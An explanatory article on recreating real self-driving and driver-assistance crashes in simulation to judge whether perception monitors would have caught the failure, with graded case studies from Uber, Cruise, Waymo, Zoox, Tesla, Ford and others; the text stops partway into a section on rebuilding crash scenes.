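# Recreating self-driving car crashes in simulation to test whether perception monitors would have caught the failure

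## What the test is and what it needs

Crash recreation is a way to test the safety equipment of self-driving cars. Engineers reproduce a real crash in a simulator, then run it again with software the car did not have at the time. They can use this method to test a perception monitor, which is a separate check on the software that works out what is around the car. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h at night hits a dark delivery van stopped in its lane. The van was in plain view of the sensors for several seconds, but the car did not brake because its perception software never reported a van. Engineers would rerun this crash with a monitor added to see whether it would have raised an alarm in time.

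*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) explains that developers want to verify that perception gives a reliable account of the scene, while regulators want to trace the steps that led to an accident. Ordinary road testing is a slow way to do either. Showing statistically that self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers would take billions of miles, according to *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022). Recreating a crash tests the moment of danger directly, but the result is only as good as the simulator, and the 2022 paper describes building a life-like simulator as an open problem, in some respects harder than self-driving itself.

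### Cameras, lidar and radar

A camera gives the most detail about what an object is. It records colour and texture at high resolution, so software can tell a van from a bus or read a road sign. But it gives distance only indirectly, through the geometry of the image, and darkness, glare, fog and raindrops on the lens degrade the picture, according to the review *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026).

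Lidar measures distance with laser light, usually by timing how long a pulse takes to return. It produces a three-dimensional cloud of points and does not need daylight. The points lie in layers with gaps between them. *AD²* (2026) lists dark and shiny objects among those that lidar detects poorly. Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses and shorten lidar's range.

Radar does the same job with radio waves, and it also measures how fast an object is approaching. It works equally well in the dark, but its picture is coarse. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that radar is less sensitive to stationary objects, gets only weak reflections from pedestrians and is prone to false detections on metal. *AD²* treats radar as unaffected by bad weather, but Possenti and colleagues report that water and dirt on the sensor's cover weaken the signal. They also describe ghost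 targets, which appear when radio waves bounce off several surfaces before returning.

The dark, stationary van is therefore difficult for all three sensors. It gives the camera little contrast and the lidar weak returns, and it has no movement to make it stand out on radar. Combining the sensors helps because they seldom fail for the same reason. But software that blends their data can also hide that one of them has degraded, which is one reason for a separate check.

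### One obstacle through the driving stack

The driving stack is the software that turns sensor data into driving. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division into four modules. Perception uses the sensor data to put a box around the van, with a position, size and type. Prediction estimates where the van will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car, and control converts that plan into steering, throttle and braking. Some newer systems, called end-to-end, use a single network trained to do the whole job, though that network can still have a distinct part for each task (*Generative AI for Autonomous Driving*, 2025).

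The same collision with a stopped van can start in the perception, prediction, planning or control module. If the software doesn't detect the van, perception has failed. If it detects the van correctly but expects it to drive off and clear the lane, prediction has failed. If it has the van in the right place and expects it to stay there, but still chooses a path that runs into it, planning has failed. If the plan was to stop but the car braked too gently, control has failed. A perception monitor can reasonably be expected to catch only the first of these failures.

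Wang and colleagues devised a procedure for making this distinction. They compare the perception boxes with the true positions in the simulator, giving more weight to objects near the car. They compare each predicted path with the object's true path, shifted by perception's position error so that this error is not counted again as a prediction error. A plan counts as wrong if it collides with an object that the earlier modules had reported, and control counts as wrong if the car departs from the planned position and speed. They attribute a collision to one module only if no other module erred shortly before impact. Two existing tools that search for crashes, run for six hours each on an open-source driving stack, produced 98 and 265 collisions. Perception alone accounted for 9 and 6 of them. In 47 and 190 cases no single module was responsible, typically because several had erred. These proportions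 come from one stack in one simulator, but they are a reason not to assume that a crash has one cause.

A perception failure means that the car's picture of its surroundings is wrong in a way that matters for driving. It takes four main forms:

- a missed detection, where the software does not report a real object
- a misplaced object, such as a van reported one lane to the left
- a misclassified object, such as a pedestrian reported as a pole, which leads the software to expect no movement
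- an invented object, which can make the car brake for nothing

Any of these failures can happen when nothing is broken. The industry standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. A neural network can give the wrong answer without any software error. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a dog, when the network's training included no category for dogs, and an overturned truck, which belongs to a familiar category but looks unlike its other members. Networks also make mistakes on ordinary scenes.

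Many perception errors do not cause a driving failure. Wang and colleagues took 100 simulated drives that had gone normally and randomly enlarged, shrank or shifted the perception boxes. About 3% of the drives ended in failure with distortions of up to 10%, rising to about 19% with distortions of up to 50%. The rest of the stack usually compensated for the error, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every imperfect box would mostly interrupt safe driving.

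### Monitors, and what happens after an alarm

A perception monitor is a separate check that runs while the car drives and raises an alarm when perception output or sensor input looks unreliable. It can examine the data entering a perception network, the activity inside the network or the objects the network detects, and it can compare those objects with another sensor's signal. Ferreira and colleagues stress that monitors should be simple because they must be highly reliable themselves.

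Ferreira and colleagues count the corrective action as part of the monitor, while Antonante and colleagues limit the term to diagnosis and leave the response to the car's designer. The narrower sense is more useful for testing, because a good alarm can trigger a bad response. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, connected a collision-risk monitor to a rule that stopped the car whenever the estimated risk was high. In simulated dangerous scenarios, the collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. That drop reflects both the monitor and the braking rule, so a different rule would have changed it even with the same monitor.

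After an alarm, the car can warn a human driver, brake immediately, or make a controlled stop, either in its lane or off the road. It can also continue with reduced functions, for example at a lower speed. Each response carries a risk. Ferreira and colleagues point out that handing control to a person is hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

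The available responses depend on who is responsible for the driving. The US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a Level 2 driver assistance system as one that can steer and control speed at the same time while the driver stays fully and continuously engaged. The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which adds that a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has that role. A Level 4 system must reach what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, without human help. At Level 3, the system does the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request.

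For the car approaching the van, whether an alarm is useful depends on who or what has to respond to it. In a Level 2 car, the alarm must reach a person, who has to look up, understand the scene and brake. In a driverless car, it goes to software that can brake almost at once, but nobody is there to correct the software if it responds wrongly.

### Ways of running the crash again

Log replay feeds the recorded sensor data back through the software. This can show whether a monitor would have raised an alarm, but not whether the alarm would have prevented the crash, because the recorded data doesn't change if the software decides to brake.

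Closed-loop simulation removes that limit. The car's actions change its position, and the simulator generates new sensor data for each new position. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes each step as an alternation between the driving software's action and the synthesis of sensor data. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses a mixed arrangement in which the car under test drives freely, but the other road users follow their recorded paths and do not react to it. This can distort the result. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that replaying recorded traffic inflated collision rates while under-counting the collisions that the tested car caused. In such a set-up, a car that brakes hard in response to a monitor's alarm might be hit from behind by a recorded vehicle that cannot react.

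Ground truth means the actual positions and types of the objects in the scene. A simulator has this information exactly because it placed the objects. With real recordings, people or other software have to label the objects afterwards, and the labels contain mistakes. The test uses ground truth only for scoring, because a monitor with access to it would have a far easier problem than it does on the road.

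Fault injection means deliberately inserting an error so that engineers don't have to wait for one to occur. Possenti and colleagues provide 94 routines that corrupt sensor data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) at four levels of severity, with a label on every affected frame. Other tests alter the output of perception instead, for instance by deleting a van from the list of detected objects. Where the error is inserted affects which monitors the test can fairly evaluate. Deleting the van leaves a clean image of it in the camera data, so a monitor that checks for degraded images would have nothing to detect.

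### Four conditions for a caught crash

The claim that a monitor "would have caught" a crash combines four separate conditions:

1. The same perception failure recurs in the simulation.
2. The monitor raises an alarm.
3. The alarm leaves enough time to act.
4. The monitor is quiet enough in ordinary driving for its users to leave it switched on.

A recreated crash can look convincing to a person and still fail to reproduce the original error. If the perception software detects the simulated van, the monitor has no error to catch. Flaws in the simulated images can also cause errors that would not occur on the road. Li and colleagues measured how well one end-to-end system, UniAD, detected objects in real camera images and in their own reconstructions of the same drives, from the recorded viewpoint. Its average precision, a standard detection score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.380 on the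 real images to 0.265 on the reconstructions. Some of the missed detections in such a simulator therefore come from the simulation gap, the difference between how software behaves on simulated data and on the real data it stands for.

Even when the failure recurs, the monitor may not raise an alarm. Antonante and colleagues describe a simple test that compares the obstacles the camera finds with those the lidar finds and reports a fault when the two disagree. If both miss the van, they agree, and the test can pass. An alarm also has to be about the failure being studied. If it sounds throughout the drive because of a smear on the lens, the monitor has not detected that the van is missing from the list of objects.

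The alarm must also come early enough to prevent the crash. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the impact if nobody acts. A car at speed *v* that brakes at a constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, which it would cover in *v*/2*a* seconds at its original speed. To stop short of a stationary obstacle, it therefore needs a lead time of at least *r* + *v*/2*a*, where *r* is the delay between the alarm and the start of braking. At 50 km/h, with hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, *v*/2*a* is about 1.0 second. An automatic system with a delay of 0.2 seconds would need an alarm 1.2 seconds before impact, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond would need one 2.5 seconds before impact. If the alarm came 1.5 seconds before impact, the automatic system would prevent the crash, but the driver would only start braking at the moment of impact.

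A monitor that sounded continuously would meet the requirements on alarm and timing in every crash. It would be useless, but only ordinary driving would reveal that, and a recreated crash contains almost none. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) offers three measures for weighing a monitor's benefit against the disruption it causes. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the loss of normal service the monitor causes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors on a vision system for landing aircraft, where about 20% of images led to errors. Used together, the monitors correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3.

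Testing a monitor on mostly dangerous scenes also makes its alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary driving. Xiong and colleagues tested one monitor design, with UniAD as the driving software, on recorded city driving and on simulated emergencies. In the recordings, about 8% of the planned paths came too close to another road user. With the alarm threshold set to catch half of those cases, 63% of the alarms were correct. In the simulated emergencies, about half of the cases were dangerous, and the corresponding figure was 95%.

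## Which reported crashes involved a perception failure

Before engineers recreate a perception failure, they need to know that one happened. The crash scene rarely shows this, because a planning error can cause the same collision. Engineers can distinguish the two only by using the data the car recorded. The manufacturer usually holds that data, so outsiders learn only what an investigator, a regulator or the company chooses to publish.

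### Where the evidence comes from

The most detailed accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB obtained a playback of the car's sensor data and published a table showing how the software had classified her at each stage of the approach. Investigators had less data for the two Ford crashes covered in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). One car had kept two seconds of data on the vehicle ahead of it, but investigators had no such record from the other. Federal rules do not require manufacturers to record this kind of data.

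Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, commissioned the engineering consultancy Exponent to study a crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise gave the study to California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied, and the public copy has many blank passages.

Recall reports are a second source. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, even if the remedy is only a software update. The company describes the defect in its own words, often briefly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, on a recall by Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo, lists incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion as the risk and gives the cause only as "NR". NHTSA also publishes a summary when it opens an investigation, at which point it has suspicions to test but no findings. One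 such summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), on the self-driving company Avride, describes 16 crashes.

Mandatory crash reports cover many more crashes, but in much less detail. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance system was active shortly beforehand. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes in which an automated driving system (Level 3 or above) was engaged during the preceding 30 seconds. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA seeks approval to collect the reports for another three years. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, including the description of what happened.

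California has also required companies testing autonomous vehicles on its roads to report collisions. On the state's form, companies give the positions and movements of the vehicles, the damage and a short account of the collision. They do not have to list the objects the software had detected. The requirement does not cover cars with driver assistance.

### A rule for grading the cases

These records differ so much in depth that the same kind of crash can look certain in one and mysterious in another. The following grades reflect the published evidence that perception failed:

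- **Established:** an investigator or the company identifies a specific perception error and connects it with what the car did wrong.
- **Probable:** the evidence points to perception, for instance because the car did not react to an object in plain view, but no published record shows what the software reported.
- **Unknown:** other explanations fit equally well, or the company has withheld the details.

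Where the company attributes the error to a different part of the driving stack, the table lists that part instead of a grade. The rule is strict about cars that drive into obvious obstacles because a collision with a visible object does not by itself show that perception missed it. In the simulated crashes that Wang and colleagues analysed, several modules had often erred together.

A crash can be graded "established" even if a perception failure was not its main cause. In both Ford crashes, for example, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause.

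| Date | System and place | What the car missed or misread | Source of the finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Tesla Autopilot, Williston, Florida | Lorry crossing the road | NTSB | Established |
| March 2018 | Uber test car, Tempe, Arizona | Pedestrian pushing a bicycle | NTSB | Established |
| March 2018 | Tesla Autopilot, Mountain View, California | Crash attenuator | NTSB | Established |
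| March 2019 | Tesla Autopilot, Delray Beach, Florida | Lorry crossing the road | NTSB | Established |
| 2022–2024 | Waymo, several collisions | Gates, chains and similar barriers | Waymo | Probable |
| March 2023 | Cruise, San Francisco | Movement of an articulated bus | Cruise | Prediction |
| October 2023 | Cruise, San Francisco | Position of a pedestrian at impact | Exponent, for Cruise | Established |
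| December 2023 | Waymo, Phoenix | Movement of a towed pickup | Waymo, in a report to NHTSA | Prediction |
| February 2024 | Ford BlueCruise, San Antonio | Stationary car | NTSB | Probable |
| March 2024 | Ford BlueCruise, Philadelphia | Stationary car | NTSB | Established |
| May 2024 | Waymo, Phoenix | Utility pole | Waymo | Established |
| March 2025 | Xiaomi SU7, Anhui, China | Barrier at roadworks, possibly detected late | Xiaomi | Unknown |
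| April 2025 | Zoox, Las Vegas | Movement of a car entering the road | Zoox | Prediction |
| May 2025 | Zoox, San Francisco | Fallen scooter rider beside the vehicle | Zoox | Probable |
| December 2025–April 2026 | Avride, Dallas and Austin | Stopped vehicles and stationary objects, among others | NHTSA | Unknown |
| August 2026 | Tesla driver assistance, Vineland, New Jersey | Not disclosed | Tesla's crash report | Unknown |

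### Uber in Tempe: detected early, never understood

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that on the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's software struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car.

The car did not miss her. It carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software first reported an object 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was travelling at about 71 km/h. The NTSB's timeline shows how the classification then kept changing:

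| Seconds before impact | Classification | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None calculated; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
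| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The changes in classification did so much harm because the software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path after each change. Without that history, it could not tell that the object was moving steadily sideways. Instead, it assumed that an unknown object was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. The woman was crossing the lanes, which neither assumption allowed for. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

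This crash involved an established perception failure. Wrong labels led to wrong predictions, so the planner did not brake. The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Even then, Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before responding, to avoid braking suddenly for false alarms. That second was meant to give the car time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. After the delay, the car sounded a warning and began to slow gently, because the software did not use full braking when it could no longer prevent a collision.

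Removing the delay would not have been enough to avoid the impact within the software's braking limit. At 71 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds needs a lead time of about 1.6 seconds. An alarm would have had to come earlier. The classification was switching back and forth from 3.8 seconds before impact, and a monitor that treated such switching as a fault could have left time for automatic braking. However, the crash record can't show how often the same switching happened around harmless objects.

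The operator also failed to prevent the crash, looking down for about five of the last six seconds and grabbing the steering wheel only 0.02 seconds before impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber had arranged for it to deactivate while Uber's software was driving. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes, and told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019).

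### Cruise: a prediction error and a misread impact

Cruise's two well-known crashes of 2023 involved different kinds of error. On 23 March, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Cruise told NHTSA that its software could inaccurately predict how articulated vehicles move. According to the passage of the recall report quoted by InsideEVs, the problem arose when an articulated vehicle's rear section completely hid its front section from the car and the vehicle then slowed nearby. The software could treat the hidden front as still moving forward and predict that the rear would follow it.

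The table lists this crash under prediction because Cruise did. The distinction between prediction and perception is small here, since the car's picture of its surroundings also includes an estimate of where the hidden front section is. But it matters for a monitor. Nothing in Cruise's description suggests that the software had lost track of the rear section, which the car was about to hit, so a monitor that looked for objects missing from perception's list might have found nothing wrong.

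On 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car struck her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on for about 6 metres with her underneath.

Exponent's analysis for Cruise separates the Cruise car's first impact with the pedestrian from the car's movement afterward. Until a Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise software had detected, classified and tracked both of them accurately, but it did not consider that they might collide, which is a limitation of prediction and planning. After that collision, its tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent. It last classified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, and at 0.25 seconds it began to brake and steer because it had detected that something occupied the space ahead. Exponent calculated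 that the car would have needed to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid her altogether, when she had only just landed in the lane. Exponent did not show that better tracking would have prevented the Cruise car's first impact with her.

The car's response after the collision is a clearer case of perception failure. Just before contact, the pedestrian was mostly hidden from the lidar sensors that supplied the collision detection system, with only one raised leg in view. The software therefore wrongly placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over after a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map mislabelled the lane edge, so the software did not accept the position as a proper stopping place.

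Cruise said in a recall report that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. The fault counts here as an established perception failure because the system got an object's position wrong, which led directly to the wrong manoeuvre. Unstable classification, which mattered so much in Tempe, made no difference to this part of the crash because, Exponent found, the collision system treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

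The car stopped because one of its rear wheels was turning at a different rate from the others. Its fault-detection system registered the mismatch 5.8 seconds after impact and ordered an immediate stop. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

A recreation of this crash has to continue past the impact. Lead time normally runs from the alarm to the impact, but here the avoidable harm began when the car moved off again, about 1.8 seconds after it hit her. A monitor could have prevented the dragging even if it had done nothing useful before the impact.

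### Waymo and Zoox: recalls with several causes

Waymo's recalls also involve both prediction and perception. On 11 December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. A second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes later. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo described the risk as incorrect prediction of another vehicle's future motion. The cars had evidently detected a vehicle, but Waymo explained that their software predicted the wrong path because the pickup was at an odd angle to the tow truck.

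In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole at low speed. Waymo's recall report stated that its perception system had given the pole a low damage score, a rating of how much harm hitting an object would do. The map also contributed because it showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. This comes close to misclassification, because the software had registered something at the pole's position but did not treat it as an object the car must avoid. A monitor that checked only whether the pole had been detected could have missed this failure.

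In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Its cars had hit such barriers 16 times since 2022, without injuries, and NHTSA had been investigating them for hitting objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. Chains are thin and gates are mostly gaps, so missed detection is a plausible explanation. But the public description covers only what the cars hit, not the software error, so a perception failure is probable but not confirmed.

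Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, issued two recalls in May 2025. The first followed an April collision in Las Vegas, where a Zoox vehicle predicted that a car approaching from the side would keep moving into the road, but the car stopped. Zoox described the error as inaccurate prediction. The second followed an incident in San Francisco in which an electric scooter rider ran into a Zoox vehicle and fell beside it. The vehicle then began to move again but did not touch the rider a second time. Zoox's remedy included better tracking of people very close to the vehicle, which suggests a perception weakness similar to the one in the Cruise crash, though a remedy is only indirect evidence of the cause.

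### Tesla: trailers and a crash attenuator

The earliest cases involve Tesla's driver assistance system, Autopilot. In May 2016 a Model S using Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The NTSB found that the car's automation did not identify the lorry and that Tesla had not designed it to. The car neither warned the driver nor braked, and the driver died.

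A very similar crash killed the driver of a Tesla Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Again, a lorry was crossing the road and the car did not slow. The NTSB reported that Autopilot's vision system did not consistently detect and track the lorry as an object or a threat. The system may therefore have detected the lorry briefly, which would make the failure closer to Uber's unstable tracking than to never detecting the lorry at all.

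In March 2018, a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, hit a crash attenuator, a crushable barrier that protects cars from the end of a concrete wall. Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane into the triangular area where a ramp splits from the motorway, which the NTSB attributed to limitations in how its vision software followed lane markings. The car then accelerated towards the barrier without detecting it. A monitor might have caught either perception error, but an alarm about the lane would have come earlier.

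All three count as established perception failures under the grading rule, even though the systems were not designed to detect these objects, because a perception failure need not involve a malfunction. If no part of the software was designed to detect crossing trailers, the failure should be easier to recreate than a chance error by a neural network, because it should recur whenever engineers repeat the situation.

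Other Tesla crashes have less complete public explanations. They include a 2020 collision with an overturned truck in Taiwan and the nine incidents, one of them fatal, in an NHTSA investigation of driving in reduced visibility.

### Ford BlueCruise: missed and discarded

The two Ford crashes of 2024 are the clearest examples of a driving system failing to detect a stationary car. Both involved a Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on approved motorways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. The crashes happened at night, at around 120 km/h, and in neither case did the driver or the car brake.

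In Philadelphia, on 3 March, the Ford hit a Hyundai Elantra that had stopped in the left lane behind a disabled car. Two people died. The car's BlueCruise recorder saved five readings a second for the last two seconds. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, it recorded a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead, which the NTSB said was probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds it recorded no vehicle, although an image from the Ford's forward camera at 1 second shows a car in the lane about 30 metres away. A stationary vehicle first appeared in the data at 0.4 seconds, 15 metres ahead. The software gave it a confidence of 0 out of 5, and automatic emergency braking required a 5.

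The NTSB concluded that the late detection most likely came from radar alone, because the camera system had not registered a threat. The recorder saved data only on the vehicle that the software had chosen as the one ahead in its lane, so it may not show everything the car detected. Even so, the camera's failure to register a threat, the late appearance and the zero confidence are all consistent with a perception failure, and the case is established as one.

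It is less clear how long the Ford had to detect the Elantra. The road gave a clear view for about 5 seconds at that speed, but the swerving car may have blocked it for part of that time. The recording was too short for the NTSB to tell when that car changed lanes, and it is also too short to test a monitor. At 117 km/h, with braking at 7 metres per second squared, an automatic system needs an alarm about 2.5 seconds before impact, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond needs one about 3.8 seconds before. The recording begins after both of these times.

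The record of the San Antonio crash on 24 February is less detailed. The Ford hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was lit by street lights, and the view was clear for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds of driving. The NTSB named the inability of the car's automation to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. But this was only probably a perception failure, because without a record of the objects the software reported, it is hard to tell whether the software missed the Honda or detected it and failed to respond.

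The NTSB listed the automation's failure to detect the car as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash, for which little data is available. The data for the Philadelphia crash is much better, but the NTSB did not list a detection failure among its causes. It blamed the driver's impairment and distraction, excessive speed and the way Ford had let BlueCruise exceed the limit. A list of crashes based only on official causes would therefore omit the better documented perception failure.

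Better detection might not have been enough in either case. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles, defined as those its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told investigators that at long range the sensors can mistake signs, bridges and other fixed structures for stopped vehicles, and that braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. The 65 mph cutoff did not apply to emergency braking, but Ford did not expect that system to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary car at night and at motorway speed.

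A driving system can therefore miss a stationary vehicle because its sensors fail to detect it or because its software discards the detection. If the camera and radar both miss the vehicle, a monitor that only compares their outputs cannot catch the error. If the software discards a radar signal, a monitor could still use that signal, but it would then be prone to the same false alarms that led Ford to discard such signals.

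### Crashes that only look like perception failures

An alert shortly before impact can be as hard to interpret as no alert. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway in Anhui, China, and three people died. According to the data Xiaomi released, the car was on driver assistance at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later, and the car crashed within a few seconds of the warning. At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond needs a warning about 3.8 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle to stop in time.

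The warning probably came too late, but the published times do not show why. Perception may have detected the barrier late, or it may have detected it earlier but the warning system required more certainty before issuing a warning. An engineer who recreated the crash by delaying detection would be assuming that late detection was the cause.

The Avride crashes show why video alone is a poor basis for identifying a perception failure. NHTSA opened its investigation on 6 May 2026, after reviewing footage of 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which led to an alleged minor injury. An operator was supervising the car in every crash. The footage showed cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for slow or stopped vehicles ahead, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. Some of these crashes resemble the Ford crashes, but NHTSA did not attribute any of them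 to perception. It described the problem as possible "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", which is a judgement about driving behaviour.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers Avride's August 2026 recall of 223 vehicles for unsafe sideways movements, such as merging without leaving enough room for a car in the next lane. Avride attributes these movements to inaccurate manoeuvres that its software could carry out "with high confidence", which could describe a planner working from either a correct or an incorrect picture of the road. The remedy added limits on lane changes, which suggests a planning problem, and a later update warns the operator of a possible collision. The recall does not explain why Avride cars hit stopped vehicles and stationary objects, so it remains unknown whether perception failed in those crashes.

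Even less is known about some recent fatal crashes, where reports show that driver assistance was engaged but give little indication of which part of it failed, if any did. On 22 August 2026 a Tesla crossed the grass median of a highway in Vineland, New Jersey, and struck an oncoming car, killing its driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had told NHTSA its driver assistance was "Verified Engaged", in a report with other information redacted. The car may have misread the lane, or the driver may have overridden the steering. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further cases in November with the same limitation.

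### Patterns in the graded cases

Half of the ten cases graded established or probable involve something stationary: the attenuator, the two stopped cars, the pole, and the gates and chains. The two crossing trailers are similar because a lorry moving straight across the road has almost no speed along the car's direction of travel, so a radar that measures approach speed registers it much like a fixed object. Manufacturers have a strong reason to distrust such signals, since every sign and bridge produces them. The resulting weakness is systematic, and engineers can study it well in simulation by placing a stationary object in the road and varying its distance, lighting and shape.

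In the Tempe crash and the October 2023 Cruise crash, by contrast, the car detected the person well in advance but then failed to identify or locate her consistently. A monitor designed to find missing objects would have been checking for the wrong problem, at least early on, because the relevant sign was inconsistency over time.

The published evidence also shows little sign of broken equipment. Uber's system reported no sensor failure on the fatal trip, Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise crash, and the Ford in Philadelphia recorded normal values for camera blockage. A monitor that checked only for dirty, blocked or malfunctioning sensors would probably not have raised an alert in any of the three crashes.

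Several of the driverless taxi crashes involved prediction errors. The bus, the towed pickup and the car in Las Vegas were all visible, but the software misjudged how they would move. These crashes are poor tests of a perception monitor, and including them would lower its apparent success rate by counting failures it isn't designed to catch.

### What the records leave out

These proportions are not estimates of how often perception fails on the road. The NTSB investigates few road crashes and tends to choose serious ones, so the best-documented failures are mostly fatal and mostly at high speed. Companies file recalls for defects they acknowledge. Near misses, in which a car fails to detect an object but passes it without contact, would be the most useful evidence of how common these failures are, but they seldom leave any public record.

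Mandatory reporting covers only the crashes a company learns about. Ford reported 35 incidents involving its driver assistance between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB found that Ford had learned of 16 of them from drivers or their representatives and only two from data the car had sent automatically, and one of those two turned out to have come from the driver. Ford learned of another by searching social media and of one more from an NTSB inquiry. The agency found that manufacturers differed widely in how many crashes they reported and how they had learned of them, and concluded that the federal data was probably not comprehensive. A manufacturer with better data connections to its cars can therefore appear to have more crashes than one that rarely learns of them.

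Companies can also shape the first account of a crash. On the morning after the October 2023 collision, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise published, found that the company did not mention this when it briefed regulators. Staff intended to play a video of the crash without describing the dragging, but connection problems in three of the meetings probably prevented officials from seeing it properly. The version Cruise showed to journalists stopped before its car reached the pedestrian. On that evidence, an outsider would have classified the crash as one caused by another driver and missed the perception failure.

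Exponent's published study of the October crash gives speeds, positions and timing to within hundredths of a second, so an outside team could closely reproduce how everyone moved. But the public copy redacts much of the detailed analysis of what the software was detecting around the moment of impact, so the team would have to guess at parts of the perception failure it wanted a monitor to catch.

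## Rebuilding the road, the traffic and the motion

To recreate a crash, engineers first rebuild the road and the movement on it. The simulated car has to approach the same obstacle at the right speed and in the right light for engineers to work out what its sensors would have registered. The records are usually incomplete, so engineers have to decide how to treat the missing details.

A crash in Taiwan shows the problem because traffic cameras filmed it but the public accounts include no data from the car. On the morning of 1 June 2020, a Tesla Model 3 hit a delivery truck lying on its side on National Highway 1. According to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020), the driver told police he had set Autopilot to 110 km/h and expected the car to stop for obstacles. The car went through the roof of the truck, and neither driver was seriously hurt.

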